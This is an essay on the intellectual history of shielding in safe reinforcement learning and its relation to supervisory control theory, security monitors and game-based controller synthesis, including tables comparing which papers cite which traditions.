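The 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Bettina Könighofer, Roderick Bloem and others, cites Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper twice. It first lists supervisory control among the fields whose techniques people use to compute shields, along with reactive synthesis, theorem proving and model checking. It later says that shielding "can be interpreted in the general framework of supervisory control theory". Könighofer and Bloem also co-wrote the 2015 hardware paper and the 2017 preprint, so this acknowledgement comes from two of the inventors of shields. The review also thanks Ehlers for his "great contributions" to shields for reinforcement learning.

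They describe supervisory control as a theory of how a high-level controller, the shield, can disable actions of lower-level controllers, such as a learning agent. This differs slightly from Ramadge and Wonham's original account, in which the supervisor disables events of the plant and needs no second controller. The two descriptions agree if the agent counts as part of the plant.

The table below covers six texts on shielding and three that start from supervisory control, and lists what each text cites when discussing earlier work. These texts matter to the comparison for other reasons and are not a random sample. They can show whether a citation appears in a particular place, but not how common it is in the whole literature.

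| Text | Starts from | Cites the other tradition? | Cites work on permissive strategies, policies or controllers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues, preprint (2017) | shielding | no | Junges and colleagues |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, conference version (2018) | shielding | no | Junges and colleagues |
| Raman and colleagues (2022) | supervisory control | no | no |
| Chen (2023) | supervisory control | yes | no |
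| *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) | shielding | yes | Dräger and colleagues, Junges and colleagues |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) | shielding | no | yes, in connection with an earlier shield |
| Heck and colleagues (2026) | shielding | yes | yes, several |
| Cano and colleagues (2026) | shielding | yes | Bernet and colleagues |
| Gu and Zhu (2026) | supervisory control | yes | Dräger and colleagues |

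Three of the six shielding texts cite supervisory control, and all three date from 2025 or later. All six cite work on permissive control, including those that don't cite Ramadge and Wonham. Shielding researchers seem to have taken the idea of forbidding as little as possible from their own field, where it already had a name and a literature.

Cano and colleagues acknowledge the older theory most explicitly. They call maximally permissive strategies and the repeated removal of losing states "classical", and cite Ramadge and Wonham, Bernet and colleagues, and two works on infinite games. One of the paper's three authors is Thomas Henzinger, whose work on controllers both Ehlers and Alshiekh had cited. Heck and colleagues group shields, safety masks and supervisory control together as methods developed for models without probabilities or for absolute guarantees. However, a paper from the same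 month by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues surveys shields, penalty methods and methods from continuous control without mentioning supervisors.

### What a missing citation proves

Researchers may know a paper well and still not cite it. The 2025 review has 40 references, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* is not among them, even though Könighofer and Bloem, who co-wrote the review, also wrote that paper with Alshiekh and three others. For the first use of shields in reinforcement learning, the review instead cites *Shield synthesis*, a 2017 article about reactive systems. The omission may be a mix-up between two papers from the same year.

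A citation also doesn't prove that a researcher knows the cited work well. Chen cites the shielding paper but presents history-dependent blocking as the main novelty of a supervisor, even though the water tank's shield in that paper already blocks actions based on history.

A reference list is weak evidence of what researchers knew, but better evidence of what they thought their readers needed. In 2017, the shielding researchers evidently thought their readers didn't need supervisory control.

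### The view from supervisory control

Supervisory control researchers also overlooked shielding. In January 2022, more than four years after the shielding preprint, Raman and colleagues wrote that "to the best of our information" theirs was the first work to bridge supervisory control and reinforcement learning. None of their nine references is on shielding. One is a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning that Alshiekh and colleagues also cite, but it appeared too early to lead Raman and colleagues to shields for learning agents.

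Their method is much like a pre-shield. While learning, the agent may choose only actions that do not take the specification's automaton into a violation. It also learns separate action values for each state of that automaton, so what it learns can depend on the history. Alshiekh and colleagues had let the agent observe the shield's state for the same reason. The researchers behind this method knew supervisory control well and rebuilt part of shielding, apparently without knowing that shielding existed.

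The claim to be first also leaves out older work within supervisory control. Tatsushi Yamasaki and Toshimitsu Ushio combined the two fields in the early 2000s, for example in *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Their supervisor learns which sets of events to allow from the costs it receives for disabling events and for the events that occur. This suits a designer who can't write a precise specification or plant model. In shielding, by contrast, the agent learns under a supervisor that is fixed and correct from the start.

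*Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Lin, 2019) is another apparent predecessor, since it combined supervisors with Markov decision processes before Raman and colleagues did. Its algorithm learns an automaton for the supervisor from counterexamples, which a verification tool finds when a proposed supervisor fails. Despite the title, this is not reinforcement learning. The learning happens at design time and involves no rewards.

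Raman and colleagues therefore overstate how new their work was. They may have been the first to put a learning agent under a supervisor and describe the result in Ramadge and Wonham's terms, but others had already combined the two fields, and shields had already restricted learning agents in much the same way. Their most useful contribution was the controllability test before training, which they took directly from the older theory.

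By 2026 at least some researchers were reading both literatures. Gu and Zhu cite Ramadge and Wonham, both early shielding papers, and the work of Dräger and colleagues on permissive controllers. They liken a maximally permissive supervisor to a shield that interferes minimally, then show that maximal permissiveness can be a poor choice for an agent that keeps repeating refused requests. They also cite a 2012 paper by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, which characterises maximally permissive supervisors for agent programs with uncontrollable actions. That paper appeared at a leading conference on autonomous agents, so supervisory control had reached artificial intelligence research five years before shielded learning appeared.

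### Security monitors

Computer security is a third field that studies devices which watch a system and step in before it breaks a rule. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable security policies* (2000) studies monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would violate a policy. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they must act on the finite history so far.

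Schneider's monitor can stop the program at any step, so in Ramadge and Wonham's terms there are no uncontrollable events. Every specification is therefore controllable, and Schneider's theory needs no counterpart of the controllability condition. The only remaining condition is that the specification be a safety property.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013) distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the passing of time, and work out which policies the monitor can still enforce. A policy is unenforceable if an action that the monitor can only observe could break it. This condition closely resembles controllability, and it appeared in the security literature 26 years after Ramadge and Wonham's paper.

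Shielding researchers openly connect their work to runtime enforcement, the general name for the methods that grew out of work like Schneider's. The 2015 hardware paper is subtitled "Runtime Enforcement for Reactive Systems". Cano and colleagues cite Schneider and later work on edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They say shields differ because they must react at once and may interfere only when necessary. A supervisor can forbid actions but not insert them, so the post-shield, which replaces one action with another, is closer to an edit automaton than to anything in the basic theory of supervisors.

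### How the idea travelled through game theory

The games that shielding researchers use also have links to supervisory control. In 1986 Thistle and Wonham wrote about control problems in temporal logic, which is now the usual language for shield specifications. In the 1990s computer scientists in turn took up control problems. In *On the synthesis of discrete controllers for timed systems*, Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis (1995) compute controllers by solving games. They work backwards with an operator that finds a set's "controllable predecessors", the states from which the controller can force the next state into that set. A shield's algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. Pnueli had introduced temporal logic to computer science in the 1977 paper that both Ehlers and Alshiekh cite.

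Igor Walukiewicz's work provides another link. With Arnold and Vincent, he showed in *Games for synthesis of controllers with partial observation* (2003) that Ramadge and Wonham's problem amounts to finding winning strategies in parity games. A year earlier, he, Bernet and Janin had compared strategies by the behaviours they allow. They noted that a parity game may have no winning strategy that allows everything the other winning strategies allow. But there is always one that allows everything allowed by the memoryless winning strategies, which look only at the current state. They find it by turning the parity game into a safety game, whose most permissive strategy is easy to compute.

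A researcher trained in reactive synthesis around 2010 could thus learn to compute a maximally permissive strategy without reading a single paper on supervisory control. Still, some of what they learned came through people who knew Ramadge and Wonham's work.

### What shielding repeated and what it added

Supervisory control has older counterparts to many of the questions that shielding researchers have studied since 2015. The shielding works in the table are examples and may not be the first of their kind.

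| Question | Supervisory control | Shielding |
|---|---|---|
| What is the least restrictive safe device? | Wonham and Ramadge (1987) | Bloem and colleagues (2015) |
| What if the device can't see everything? | Lin and Wonham (1988) | Carr and colleagues (2022) |
| Can it decide by looking only a few steps ahead? | Chung, Lafortune and Lin (1992) | Könighofer and colleagues (2020) |
| Can several devices share the work? | Rudie and Wonham (1992) | Elsayed-Aly and colleagues (2021) |
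| What if the task must eventually be finished? | Thistle and Wonham (1994) | Anand and colleagues (2025) |
| What if the model is uncertain? | Lin (1993) | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) |

The gap is roughly three decades in every row. Shielding researchers came close to repeating an older result only in the first row, where the two algorithms keep the same states and forbid the same actions for safety properties. In the other rows, they answered the same question as the older work in a different way. For example, Könighofer and colleagues measure the risk of an action, while the supervisor with limited lookahead does not use probabilities.

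The proof that a shield interferes minimally partly repeats earlier work. Supervisory control theory had already established the proof's worst-case argument for supervisors, but Alshiekh and colleagues also connect that argument to the probabilistic models that reinforcement learning uses.

The larger additions from shielding research concern the learning agent. Researchers had to ask whether a learning algorithm still converges when a supervisor removes some of its actions, how to assign credit when an action is replaced, and whether an agent trained under supervision is safe without it. Supervisory control theorists had no reason to ask these questions. Shielding researchers also developed methods for agents whose inner workings nobody can analyse, such as large neural networks.

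*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently introduced a related method, justified speculative control, which uses a theorem prover to establish which actions are safe in systems with continuous motion. Fulton and Platzer presented it in 2018 at the same conference as the shielding paper. By then, deep reinforcement learning had made unsafe exploration a pressing problem, and formal verification offered several tools for it.

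### Reinvention, common descent or adaptation?

Three accounts of the relationship are possible, and they fit different parts of the history.

Shields would be a reinvention of supervisors only if their inventors did not know about supervisors. Ehlers's earlier work makes this very unlikely for the 2017 paper, but it is harder to rule out for the 2015 hardware paper. Ehlers did not co-write that paper, and in the 2025 review Könighofer, Bloem and their co-authors credit Chao Wang and Robert Könighofer with inspiring the first formulation. However, hardware shields are also less similar to supervisors. They correct outputs instead of returning a list of allowed ones, and much of the 2015 paper deals with how quickly a shield can hand back control after an error, which the basic theory of supervisors does not cover.

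Shields are constructed much as supervisors are because the two methods share an ancestry. Almost all of the 2017 paper's vocabulary (safety games, winning regions, strategies and temporal logic) comes from reactive synthesis, a field that had absorbed ideas from supervisory control in the 1990s. The paper does say that a shield "disables" actions, as a supervisor disables events, but the word is too ordinary to prove that the researchers knew the older theory. They had no need to borrow from it, since their own field already had a complete method for computing permissive strategies.

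The 2017 paper adapted an existing device to reinforcement learning. It presents its shield as a version of that device "geared to the needs of the learning setting" and names the two closest earlier methods. Calling the work an adaptation also best fits the paper's claims, which don't include discovering how to forbid as little as possible.

Shielded learning is most fairly described as an adaptation of a known construction to a new use, rather than a reinvention. The construction came from game-based synthesis and is related to the older theory of supervisory control. The shielding papers from 2017 and 2018 left that theory out, so readers who knew only those papers could not have found it through them. The first page of the journal version by Ehlers and colleagues, printed in the same year as the shielding preprint, would have shown those readers where to look.
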